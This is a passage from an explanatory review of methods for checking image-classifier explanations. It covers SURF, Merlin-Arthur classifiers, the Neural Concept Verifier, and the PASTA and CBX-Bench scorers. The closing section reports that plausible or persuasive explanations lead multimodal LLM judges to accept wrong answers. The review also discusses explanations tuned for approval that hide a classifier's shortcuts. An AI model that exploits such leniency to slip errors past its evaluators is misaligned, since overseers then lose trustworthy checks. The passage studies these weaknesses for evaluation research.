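Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that SURF doesn't apply to earlier layers, where the path from the concepts to the output isn't linear. Researchers who study those layers use the kinds of tests that SURF was meant to replace. *FaCT* (2025) deletes concepts in the early layers of image classifiers. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) rebuilds a language model's internal state from a sparse autoencoder's features and runs the rest of the model on it. This tests whether the features preserve the information that the rest of the model uses, but that part of the model involves too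 much computation for a reader to follow. A surrogate for early layers may not be able to be both simple and accurate.

A low SURF error also does not mean that the concepts have the right names, because swapping the labels "wheel" and "window" would not change the error.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that concept names can be badly wrong even when the output looks right. The paper studies systems that turn an existing network's features into scores for named concepts and train a new final classifier on those scores. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, random directions in the feature space gave about the same accuracy as an equal number of named concepts. This happens because scores along enough random directions preserve the information in the features, much as enough equations determine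 the unknowns, and the final classifier can learn to extract it.

Schmalwasser and colleagues then used artificial pictures of single objects, each with a known shape, colour and texture. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, supplied the concept labels for training. The final classifier got essentially every picture right. When they replaced it with the correct rule, under which a red striped square must score high on "red", "striped" and "square", accuracy fell to 4%, compared with 3% for guessing. The trained classifier had learned to get the right answers from wrongly named concepts.

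The kind of labelling error mattered more than the number of errors. With a quarter of the correct labels flipped at random, the system still learned the concepts, and the correct rule gave 98% accuracy. Random errors largely cancel out in training. Grounding DINO's errors were systematic. It was trained on natural photographs and often failed to detect the same properties in drawn shapes.

SURF's surrogate isn't trained, so it can't compensate for bad concepts as the trained classifier did. To check whether the concept names are right, a developer would still need images labeled with their concepts, and would have to compare each concept's activations with those labels.

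## Merlin-Arthur classifiers: training a model to verify highlighted regions

Schmalwasser and colleagues' final classifier learned to give the right answers from wrongly named concepts. Something similar can happen with highlighted regions if one network selects part of each picture and a second network learns to name the class from that part alone. The two networks may develop a code that has little to do with what the parts show, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the selected parts are good evidence.

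Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, designed a training procedure to break such codes. The names come from a type of proof in complexity theory, in which an untrusted prover, Merlin, tries to convince a verifier, Arthur. The procedure has three players:

- Merlin selects a small piece of the picture that should lead Arthur to the correct class.
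- Morgana, an adversary, selects a piece of the picture that should lead Arthur to a wrong class.
- Arthur, a neural network, receives one piece with no sign of who selected it, and either names a class or answers "don't know".

After training, the piece Merlin sends serves as the explanation of Arthur's answer. Arthur is both the evaluator and the predictor. Arthur never receives the rest of the picture, so the rest can affect the answer only through Merlin's choice of piece.

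### Sea for boats, sky for islands

In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, a dataset contains pictures of boats and pictures of islands, and sea and sky appear equally often in both. Without Morgana, Merlin can send a patch of sea whenever the picture shows a boat and a patch of sky whenever it shows an island. Arthur learns that sea means "boat" and sky means "island", and gets every picture right. A user who saw the patches would wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises boats by the water, when Merlin has recognised the boat from the whole picture and used the patch to signal the answer to Arthur.

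Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found such a code in L2X, a published method that trains a selector and a predictor together. On MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of handwritten digits, L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from a single pixel of each image. The pixel's position conveyed the answer, since ten positions are enough to signal ten digits.

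They exposed the code by training a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on pictures with pixels hidden at random, so that the choice of pixels carried no information about the digit. EVAL-X identified the digit from L2X's selected pixels 11.4% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The comparison is a little unfair to L2X, because random hiding left about half of each picture visible, so EVAL-X would rarely have been trained on a picture with only one visible pixel. Still, a single pixel doesn't contain enough information to identify 96% of digits. On chest X-rays, where the task was to tell an enlarged heart from a normal one, accuracy fell from 75.0% with L2X's own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X.

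ROAR, the test that deletes pixels and retrains the classifier, can miss this problem. Jethani and colleagues point out that the retrained classifier learns from pictures the selector has masked, so it can learn the code too.

Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on randomly masked pictures, so the selector has to work with a predictor that hasn't learned any code. REAL-X classified 93.8% of the digits correctly, and EVAL-X classified 86.7% correctly from the same pixels. The test favours REAL-X, because its predictor was trained in the same way as EVAL-X. Two radiologists, whose judgement doesn't have that weakness, ranked four methods' explanations of 50 X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 3.57 for L2X.

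An earlier experiment also trained the verifier separately from the selectors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by judging debates between those systems. As a first test, they trained a digit classifier on a few random pixels per picture and made it the judge of a game between two search algorithms that had access to the whole picture. The algorithms took turns revealing pixels, one to support the correct digit and the other to support a wrong digit that it had to name at the start. The table shows how often the judge was right.

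| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

The judge didn't change during the game, so neither side could establish a code with it. Irving and colleagues fixed it for a different reason. Training the judge together with the debaters would require knowing the right answers, which debate is supposed to do without. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels on the pen strokes, so the honest player couldn't refute an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

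### How Morgana breaks the code

Arthur, unlike the debate judge, learns together with Merlin, and this is why the procedure needs an adversary. With the boats and islands, training would go as follows:

1. Morgana finds that a patch of sky from a boat picture makes Arthur answer "island".
2. Training penalises the wrong answers, and Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky.
3. Merlin's patches of sea and sky stop producing correct answers.
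4. Merlin switches to pieces that occur in only one class, such as the hull of a boat, which Morgana can't find in a picture of an island.

Let $p_c$ be the probability that Arthur gives to the correct class and $p_0$ the probability of "don't know". With $m$ for Merlin's piece and $\hat m$ for Morgana's, Arthur's training minimises

$$L = -(1-\gamma)\,\log p_c(m)\; -\; \gamma\,\log\big[p_c(\hat m) + p_0(\hat m)\big]$$

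The first term is small when Arthur names the correct class from Merlin's piece. The second is small when Arthur names the correct class from Morgana's piece or abstains. Merlin looks for pieces that make the first term small, and Morgana looks for pieces that make the second large. Wäldchen and colleagues set $\gamma$ above 0.5 in their digit experiments, which puts more weight on resisting Morgana.

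*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar adversary for text. It shows that a selector can create a false correlation even when the dataset contains none. In one beer review, for example, the selector picked a full stop as the evidence for a positive rating. The adversary looks for snippets that make the predictor choose the wrong class, and training then pushes the predictor towards giving each class equal probability on those snippets. For comments about a beer's appearance, this raised the agreement between the selected words and the words people had marked as relevant from an F1 score of 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100.

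### The guarantee

Developers can measure completeness and soundness on test images. Completeness is how often Arthur names the correct class from Merlin's piece. Soundness is how often Morgana fails to make Arthur name a wrong class. Both measures are necessary because a verifier that always answered "don't know" would have perfect soundness but zero completeness.

The guarantee uses these to estimate the average precision of Merlin's pieces. The precision of a piece is the probability that a picture drawn at random from all those containing it belongs to the same class as the picture Merlin selected it from. With equally many pictures of boats and islands, the precision is 50% for a patch of sea and 100% for a piece that only boats have. Computing it directly would require knowing how often every piece occurs in every class, which nobody knows for photographs.

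Write $\epsilon_c$ for the completeness error and $\epsilon_s$ for the soundness error, each taken from the class where it is larger. For two classes, Wäldchen and colleagues prove a lower limit on the average precision, $\mathrm{Pr}(M)$. Let $r = \kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha$, which is the soundness error multiplied by one factor and divided by another. The limit is then

$$\mathrm{Pr}(M) \;\ge\; 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{r}{1 - \epsilon_c + r/B}$$

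In words, if Arthur is usually right with Merlin's pieces and Morgana can rarely cause a wrong answer, Merlin's pieces must be good evidence of the class. The strength of this evidence also depends on three other numbers. The first, $B$, is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The second, the relative success rate $\alpha$, is Morgana's success rate in the wrong class divided by Merlin's in the right one, counting only pictures that contain a piece Merlin could have used.

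The remaining number, $\kappa$, is the asymmetric feature correlation. Wäldchen and colleagues explain it with 14 odd pictures:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Six pictures | one fish each, all different | one fruit each, all different |
| One picture | all six fruits | all six fish |

Each fish appears once in each class, so it isn't evidence for either class. Merlin can still send a fish to signal class 1 and a fruit to signal class 2. This code fails only for the two crowded pictures, which are also the only two that Morgana can exploit. Completeness and soundness are both 6/7, or 86%, but precision is 50%.

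The trick works because the fish are spread out in one class and crowded together in the other. For a set of pieces $F$, a piece $z$ in that set and a class $l$, the asymmetry is

$$\kappa_l(z,F) = \frac{P(x \text{ contains } z \mid x \text{ is in the other class and contains a piece from } F)}{P(x \text{ contains } z \mid x \text{ is in class } l \text{ and contains a piece from } F)}$$

For any one fish, with $l$ as class 1, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1/6, so the ratio is 6. $\kappa$ is roughly the highest average ratio that any set of pieces can reach. With $\kappa = 6$, the formula guarantees a precision of at least 36% for the 14 pictures, which is correct but weak. With $\kappa = 1$, the guarantee would be 71%, which is false.

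For a more typical case, suppose that completeness is 95%, soundness is 98% and the classes are equally large. The guarantee then depends on the two numbers that are hard to know:

| $\kappa$ | $\alpha$ | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 93% |
| 6 | 1 | 84% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 50 | 1 | 44% |

The first figure is strong, but the last is worthless because uninformative pieces already reach 50%. Wäldchen and colleagues also translate precision into mutual information, the amount by which a piece reduces uncertainty about the class. The reduction is at least $H(c) - H_b(\mathrm{Pr}(M))$, where $H(c)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the piece and $H_b(p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability $p$. For two equally likely classes, $H(c)$ is 1 bit, so a precision of 93% means that Merlin's pieces supply at least 0.63 bits on average.

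Nobody can yet compute $\kappa$ for a realistic set of photographs. It can't exceed the number of possible pieces in a picture, but that limit is too high to be useful. A square of 5 by 5 pixels fits into an MNIST picture in 576 positions, and with $\kappa = 576$ the guarantee in the first row would fall from 93% to 3%. A useful guarantee therefore requires assuming that $\kappa$ is small. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that even if a dataset contains a set of pieces like the fish, such a set will be hard for Merlin to find.

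The method handles $\alpha$ by giving Morgana at least as much computing power as Merlin. This is sensible but not guaranteed to work. The paper describes an artificial dataset in which Merlin shows pixels whose values add up to an agreed number. Merlin finds them easily because all the other pixels in that class are blank. Morgana has to search many non-blank pixels for such a combination, which is much harder.

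The proof also requires Arthur to judge each piece separately. In a debate, the judge sees what both sides have revealed. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which such a judge can always work out the class from two pieces that are each uninformative. The example works only if the judge has agreed on a strategy with Merlin, so it doesn't undermine the 2018 digit experiment, where the judge was fixed.

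### Tests on digits and census records

The formula can be checked on MNIST because the same few pixels recur in many of its simple digits. Wäldchen and colleagues trained systems to tell 2 from 4 and 6 from 9, then searched the dataset for other digits that contained Merlin's selected pixels. One selection from a 4 occurred in 13 pictures, all of them 4s. The lower bound, calculated on the assumption that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ do not weaken it, never exceeded the measured precision. It was close to that precision for larger selections but far below it for very small ones, partly because Arthur then tended to fail on one of the two digits.

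The researchers also trained systems on five digits with and without Morgana. Without her, Arthur's error rate stayed low as the selections shrank, even though the selected pixels contained less and less information about the digit. With her, the error rate rose for small selections, as it should when there is less evidence, and their measure of information passed by code fell to zero.

In a test on census records, the researchers trained a system to accept only men. Merlin could show Arthur one entry from each person's record and was penalised for showing "sex". When training ignored soundness, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could tell them apart by which entry appeared, whatever it contained. This code stopped working when training required a soundness of at least 90%. Merlin then showed "sex" despite the same penalty. Under a heavier penalty Merlin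 hid it, but accuracy fell to 45%, about the level of guessing.

Standard explanation methods were easier to fool. For each of six methods, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier that used the entry "sex" and was more than 98% accurate, but the method's explanation gave that entry little weight.

The census test also shows a limit of the method. The researchers had removed the entries for marital status and family relationship. When they restored them, Merlin mostly showed the relationship entry, and Arthur was right for 71% of people despite the heavier penalty. Morgana couldn't prevent this, because being a husband or a wife really is evidence of a person's sex. It would be up to someone reading the explanations to object to the use of that entry.

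### The Neural Concept Verifier

Photographs have far more pixels than MNIST digits, and scattered pixels mean little to a reader. *Neural Concept Verifier* (NCV; Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game with concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, CLIP scores the picture against a fixed vocabulary of 10,000 concepts taken from image captions. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 of these scores, and Arthur names the class from the selected scores or abstains. Once trained, Merlin needs only the picture's concept scores, whereas in the MNIST experiments Merlin also received the correct label.

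The table gives accuracy, which for the two Merlin-Arthur systems is the same as completeness. COCOLogic consists of everyday photographs with classes defined by logical rules about their contents.

| System | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.5% | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Merlin-Arthur on pixels | 15.3% | 35.1% | 42.6% |
| Concept bottleneck, linear | 75.4% | 68.6% | 58.8% |
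| Concept bottleneck, non-linear | 79.3% | 69.0% | 70.1% |
| NCV | 83.3% | 67.0% | 75.4% |

NCV solves the problem of scale, and its soundness was between 97.9% and almost 100%. But high soundness alone is weak evidence that a classifier works well, because the pixel-based version reached 96.3% soundness on CIFAR-100 while classifying only 15.3% of images correctly.

NCV was more accurate than ResNet-50 on two datasets, but it starts from CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so the comparison doesn't show that the game improves accuracy. The concept bottleneck models also rely on CLIP, but they received a reduced set of concept scores, while NCV's Merlin could choose from all of them. This difference may explain some of NCV's lead over those models.

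Turan and colleagues also tested whether the game discourages shortcuts. They used artificial scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in which an irrelevant property, such as the colour grey, went with a class during training but not in the test. On the version with three classes, NCV scored 94.2% in the test and a non-linear concept bottleneck model scored 95.0%. After the researchers added 105 training pictures without the shortcut, about 1% of the total, NCV scored 97.1% and the other model 94.8%. On a version with seven classes, NCV was ahead by about two points or less, both with and without such pictures. This fits the way the game works, because Morgana can only use grey to mislead if some training pictures break the link between grey and the class.

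The guarantee is of little use for these results. It covers two classes, so Turan and colleagues apply it to each class against all the others. On ImageNet, with a completeness of 67%, the formula gives a lower bound on average precision of at most 67% for a typical class. But even uninformative concepts would have a precision of 99.8% here, because two random pictures almost always both fall outside a given class. Turan and colleagues don't compute the bound for their experiments. They point out that CLIP's scores are so finely graded that the same selection practically never occurs twice, and they treat the theory as the motivation for their method. The measured soundness also applies only to the Morgana they trained, and a stronger adversary might find selections that mislead Arthur more often.

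### A link between a region and a class

Even a strong guarantee only connects a region to a class, without identifying which nameable feature in the region matters. For the Northern Flicker, it could show that the patch Merlin selected from the bird's head is good evidence of a flicker, but not whether the red stripe or the black eye made the difference. Because Arthur is as opaque as any other network, someone would have to change the colour in the patch and give it to Arthur again to find out.

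NCV does supply names, but they come from CLIP, and wrong names wouldn't change completeness or soundness, just as they don't change the SURF error. Turan and colleagues list CLIP's biases among NCV's limitations. They also haven't tested whether people understand the explanations. Their coffee mug example shows the five concepts Merlin selected most often across 32 pictures, which is easier to read than the 32 scores behind any single prediction.

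The guarantee also depends on the dataset. In PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs, water strongly predicts boats. A Merlin trained on those photographs could show water for every boat, and Morgana would have few pictures of water without boats to exploit. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that a selected piece is either good evidence in the real world or misrepresented in the data. A developer who notices that a selection is strange may therefore find a bias in the dataset.

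The main difficulty for a hospital that wants an explanation of its existing skin classifier is that Merlin and Arthur are a new classifier, and their guarantee covers only their own predictions. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt such systems for decisions like hiring, and that auditors could then test Arthur with their own Morgana. The hospital could instead train a new pair to reproduce the old classifier's predictions. The selected regions would then be good evidence of what the old classifier will predict, but not necessarily of what it relies on. If the old classifier recognised melanomas by the rulers beside them, Merlin might still select the edge of the mole, because the edge predicts the same answer.

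## PASTA and CBX-Bench: models that predict human ratings of explanations

The guarantee of a Merlin-Arthur classifier covers how well a selection predicts the class, but not whether a person finds the selection clear or convincing. Researchers have started to build evaluators that predict what people would say, so that they don't have to ask people each time. PASTA, which Kazmierczak and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, predicts how people would rate an explanation on a five-point scale. CBX-Bench, released in August 2026, uses scores from five multimodal language models to rank concept bottleneck models by the quality of their explanations.

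### The ratings behind PASTA

The ratings cover 1,000 pictures, 250 from each of four datasets. The pictures include indoor scenes, animals, vehicles and monuments. Kazmierczak and colleagues explained the predictions for these pictures with 20 methods, 14 that produce heatmaps and 6 that produce weighted concepts. Most methods work with more than one classifier, which gave 46 combinations of method and classifier. The researchers sampled 21 of these for each picture. Five of the 24 raters answered six questions about each of roughly 21,100 explanations, giving 633,000 ratings.

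The first question was "Is the provided explanation consistent with how I would explain the predicted class?" In the other questions, raters judged whether they could trust the explanation, whether it was easy to understand, whether people of any culture could understand it, and (in two versions of the question) how much it changed when the picture changed.

The first question measures plausibility, because raters answer it by comparing the explanation with their own reasons for the label. Fifteen of the raters also wrote why they would give certain pictures the predicted label. Concept explanations that shared more words with a rater's own text tended to get slightly higher ratings.

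The raters were between 19 and 37 years old and based in India. The researchers taught them about deep learning and explanation methods before they started rating, and held weekly meetings to clear up any confusion. This probably made the ratings more consistent, but it also means that they all come from people with some training in machine learning.

Kazmierczak and colleagues report that raters preferred heatmaps to concept explanations on five of the six questions. The difference was small on the questions about content. Averaging the published scores over the 46 combinations gives heatmaps 3.48 and concept explanations 3.40 for ease of understanding. On the first question, the averages are 2.83 and 2.84. (Some combinations received more ratings than others, so the researchers' own averages may differ.)

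The choice of classifier made a much larger difference. FullGrad, a heatmap method that combines gradients from many layers, scored 3.50 on the first question with a ResNet50, the highest score of all, but 2.28 with a vision transformer. A general ranking of explanation methods would hide this difference.

### A scorer that imitates the raters

The scorer produces a rating in three steps:

1. For a heatmap, it lays the colours over the picture and runs the result through the image half of a vision-language model such as SigLIP. For a concept explanation, it lists the 15 most important concepts as text and runs this through the text half.
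2. It adds the classifier's predicted label.
3. A small network turns this information into a rating. Kazmierczak and colleagues trained the network to predict the most common of the five human ratings.

The only information the scorer receives from inside the classifier is what the explanation displays. For concept explanations, it doesn't receive the photograph, so the list "beak, wing, leg" for the label "bird" gets the same rating whether or not the photograph shows a beak.

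The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Let $O_{ij}$ be the share of explanations that the scorer rates $i$ and people rate $j$, and $E_{ij}$ the share one would expect if the two ratings were unrelated. Then

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and unrelated ratings give 0. The table shows the SigLIP version's results on pictures and explanation methods absent from the scorer's training data.

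| Question | Scorer against majority rating | One rater against majority rating |
|---|---|---|
| Matches how I would explain the class | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Can be trusted | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Easy to understand | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Understandable across cultures | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Change after a light alteration | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Change after a strong alteration | 0.17 | 0.80 |

On the first question, the scorer's average squared difference from the majority rating was 53% of what unrelated ratings would produce. Its typical error was about one point on the five-point scale, so the scorer is useful for comparing averages over many explanations but unreliable for judging a single one. Agreement was much weaker on whether an explanation is easy to understand, the question that matters most for non-experts.

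The human figures are somewhat inflated because each rater's own vote counted toward the majority rating. If five raters each chose between two ratings by coin flip, each would match the majority 69% of the time. Agreement between two raters would be lower than 0.85, so the scorer may be closer to an individual rater than it appears in the table.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the scorer with an earlier benchmark of three heatmap methods. The two rankings agree only on which method comes last, although the paper describes them as consistent. RISE was well ahead of Grad-CAM in the earlier benchmark, while the scorer gave Grad-CAM 3.15 and RISE 3.11. Three methods are too few to show much about how well the scorer generalises.

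### Optimising an explanation for approval

Human ratings were almost uncorrelated with faithfulness in this dataset. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the heatmaps with a version of the deletion test that alters both relevant and irrelevant regions, as marked by the heatmap, using four kinds of alteration. The correlation between these scores and the ratings was between 0.03 and 0.11 for each of the first two questions, including the one about trust.

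The correlation between the ratings and faithfulness is low partly because the faithfulness measure barely distinguished the methods. With a vision transformer, every heatmap method had an average score of 0.02. The low correlation therefore doesn't prove that people are insensitive to faithfulness, but it does mean that these ratings can't replace a faithfulness test.

One of the experiments shows what can happen if someone does. RISE, the heatmap method in the earlier comparison, hides random parts of a picture and gives each mask a weight equal to the classifier's probability for the class. Masks that leave important regions visible get high weights and dominate the heatmap. Kazmierczak and colleagues mixed this probability with the scorer's output:

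$$w = \lambda\,S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{proba}}$$

This is ordinary RISE when $\lambda = 0$, while at $\lambda = 1$ the probability drops out and only the scorer's rating of each mask counts.

Suppose a skin classifier relies on a ruler next to the mole, and both scores run from 0 to 1. A mask that shows the ruler gets a probability of 0.9 and an approval score of 0.2. A mask that shows the mole gets 0.3 and 0.8. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the ruler still has the higher weight, 0.725 to 0.425. The weights are equal at $\lambda = 0.5$. Above that, the mole has the higher weight, so the explanation points to what a dermatologist would expect even though the classifier still relies on the ruler.

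In the experiment, a moderate weight on approval slightly improved the location of the highlights. With $\lambda = 1$, the explanations began to "hallucinate zones of interest" and to leave out others. The scorer also favoured large heatmaps. The researchers describe these effects from example pictures, so it isn't clear how often they occur. The main problem follows from the formula, because when $\lambda = 1$, two classifiers that give a picture the same label get the same explanation from the same masks, whatever each relies on. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that this setting ignores the classifier's real behaviour.

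They also tried a milder use of the score. For each picture, they computed heatmaps with several methods for the same ResNet50 and showed the one with the highest predicted rating. The chosen heatmap came from FullGrad almost half of the time. The chosen heatmaps had an average faithfulness of 0.0627, compared with 0.0579 across all the methods. The researchers conclude that choosing heatmaps this way can make explanations more appealing without making them less faithful.

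This is plausible on average, because every candidate was computed from the classifier. But selection can still hide a flaw in the classifier. If one method out of ten reveals that the classifier relies on a watermark, that method's heatmap will probably look odd and get a low score, so the user will see one of the other nine.

### CBX-Bench asks students, then five models

In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) also began by collecting human ratings. They used three concept bottleneck models (LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite) and 300 pictures of birds, everyday objects and places. For each picture, raters saw two models' explanations side by side, along with the correct class and each model's prediction. Each explanation consisted of up to five concepts with weights. Raters could prefer one explanation or call the two equally good or equally bad.

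Three people, mostly students, judged each of the 900 comparisons. With the two kinds of tie counted as one answer, all three agreed in 31.4% of comparisons and all three differed in 12.1%. If they had chosen at random among the four original answers, all three would have agreed about 16% of the time and differed about 19% of the time. Their choices were therefore far from random, but they often disagreed about which explanation was better, which limits how closely an automatic judge can match human preferences.

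Karadag and colleagues replaced the raters with five small open-weight models: InternVL3.5-8B, two versions of Qwen3.5 and two of Gemma 4. They did not train any of the models for the task. Each model scores one explanation at a time from 1 to 9. The researchers then add the five scores and rescale the total from its possible range of 5 to 45 to a range of 0 to 1. For example, scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7 add up to 33, which becomes 0.70.

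Such judges are known to be sensitive to the order in which explanations are shown, and scoring each explanation separately avoids this. When the researchers asked the models which of two explanations was better, swapping the order changed the answer in 17% to 33% of cases, depending on the model.

The next table gives the share of human judgements that the models' scores matched. The middle column covers only pictures where people had a clear favourite in all three pairs, about 99 of the 300 judging by the published percentages. The last column also includes pictures with ties.

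| Judge | Clear preferences only | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 45.5% | 44.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 47.5% | 50.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 57.5% |
| All five, scores added | 70.7% | 56.9% |

The council's large lead in the middle column may come partly from how the test treats ties. If a judge gives two explanations the same score when people preferred one, that always counts as a miss. A single model can give only nine scores, while the sum of five models' scores can take 41 values, so the council should produce fewer ties. When ties can be correct, the council's lead disappears, and Qwen3.5-9B alone does slightly better. Ties could also explain why three of the models appear to do worse than guessing in the middle column.

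Karadag and colleagues also chose the scale and the way of combining scores because these did best on these comparisons. With scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, the council recovered 67.3% of clear preferences, so results on new pictures may be a little below 70.7%. The figure rose to 83.3% where the human raters were unanimous, but the published percentages are consistent with as few as eight pictures.

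*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found moderate agreement between a model's ratings and researchers' ratings in a related setting. Multimodal language models classified pictures and explained their answers, and a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family rated the explanations on nine qualities, such as specificity and freedom from invented details. On six of the nine, its ratings of 192 explanations had a rank correlation above 0.60 with the average rating of three researchers. None of the nine qualities concerned what had caused the prediction.

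### "Faithfulness" in the judges' instructions

The instructions for the CBX-Bench council list four criteria: relevance, faithfulness, diversity and support for the prediction. The question under faithfulness is "Do weights reflect plausible discriminative importance?", meaning whether the concepts with high weights seem like good ways to tell this class from others.

The judges receive the picture, the correct class, the predicted class and the short list of weighted concepts. They can't change a concept or see how the model computed its score, so they can answer only from what they know about birds, objects and places. The criterion called faithfulness therefore measures how plausible an explanation is.

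In a concept bottleneck model, the weights describe part of the real computation, because the model predicts the class from the concept scores alone. However, the score labelled "curved horns" may not respond to curved horns.

Two such models might both label a picture "ox". The first correctly reports that most of its evidence came from palm trees. The second reports curved horns, but its "curved horns" score rises whenever the picture contains palm trees. If both animals and trees are visible, a judge who follows the instructions should prefer the second explanation, even though the first would be more useful to a developer because it reveals that the model relies on palm trees.

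The display also omits how much of the concepts' total contribution comes from the top five, which the judges would need to know. Karadag and colleagues rescale the top five contributions to add up to one before showing the concepts. If all the concepts together contribute 10 to the class score, the top five might supply 9 or only 2, and the judges would see the same numbers. The SURF error would differ between these two cases.

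Karadag and colleagues present the benchmark as a measure of explanation quality that complements accuracy, and say that ranking first does not prove an explanation is fully faithful. Explanation scores and accuracy ranked five models differently on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. V2C-CBM had the highest accuracy (84.1%) but the lowest explanation score (0.37). CaBM, which builds its explanations from image captions, had the highest explanation score (0.74) and an accuracy of 75.1%.

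The human study included neither of these models, so their benchmark results rest on the assumption that the council's ratings match people's as well for these two as they did for the other three. Three of the CBX-Bench researchers also worked on CaBM. The ranking may well be right, but a human comparison that includes CaBM would be a sensible check.

### Plausible explanations make judges more lenient

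A judge could agree with people about many explanations and still accept false ones because they sound reasonable. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JUPE, a benchmark released in October 2026. It consists of questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent details. A model had answered 180 of these questions, 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly.

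Fourteen multimodal models received each picture, question and answer and judged whether the answer was correct, first without an explanation and then with one that supported the answer. Without an explanation, they rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. This fell to 29.7% with a plain explanation and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Explanations that used persuasion techniques, such as threats or appeals to authority, had about the same effect as plain ones.

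| Judge | Wrong answers rejected: alone | Wrong answers rejected: with plain explanation | Correct answers rejected: alone | Correct answers rejected: with plain explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7% | 10.4% | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 17.7% | 20.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 22.6% | 16.7% |
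| Average of 14 | 42.4% | 29.7% | 23.3% | 12.6% |

Among judges that started near the average, InternVL3.5-8B, which is also on the CBX-Bench council, had the study's largest drop with plain explanations. Based on the published rates, its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 50%. Accepting every answer would have given 47% accuracy.

The judges also rejected fewer correct answers when they saw an explanation. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to test whether the explanations had changed the judges' ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones or only their willingness to accept answers. In this theory, each answer gives the judge some evidence that it is correct, and correct answers give more on average than wrong ones. The judge accepts an answer if the evidence exceeds a threshold.

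Let $R_w$ be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and $R_c$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and smaller shares give negative numbers. The ability to distinguish, $d'$, and the threshold, $c$, are then

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_w) + z(R_c)\big]$$

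For InternVL3.5-8B without explanations, $z(0.417) = -0.21$ and $z(0.190) = -0.88$, so $d'$ is 0.67 and $c$ is $-0.54$. With plain explanations, $d'$ falls to 0.41 and $c$ to $-1.46$. The large change in $c$ means that the judge accepts both kinds of answers much more readily.

Across all 14 judges, the threshold for accepting an answer fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation, while the average ability to distinguish correct from wrong answers showed no clear change. Overall accuracy doesn't capture most of this effect. It dropped by less than two points because the judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

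An explanation had to fit the answer to persuade the judges. Generic text with no details about the picture made them slightly stricter, and reasoning copied from a different question made them much stricter. In the study of household energy forecasts, by contrast, placebo text raised the confidence of simulated readers.

Two judges were exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments changed little whatever text came with the answer, and GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. However, on a separate set of questions about objects in pictures, plausible explanations made GPT-5.6 Luna more lenient too. Being good at the task was not enough to protect a judge. On another set of easy questions, which the judges could answer 93% correctly on their own, persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

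On the questions about objects, Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object the answer named. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with a plain explanation, and 50.3% with the explanation and the box. This suggests that pointing to an object, as region-based explanations do, can make a claim more convincing even when it is wrong.

Telling the judges to be conservative raised their average rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter relative to explanations alone. For one Gemma model, this more than offset the effect of the explanations, but for InternVL3.5-8B, it lowered the rejection rate by a point. A developer would have to test any such fix on the particular judge.

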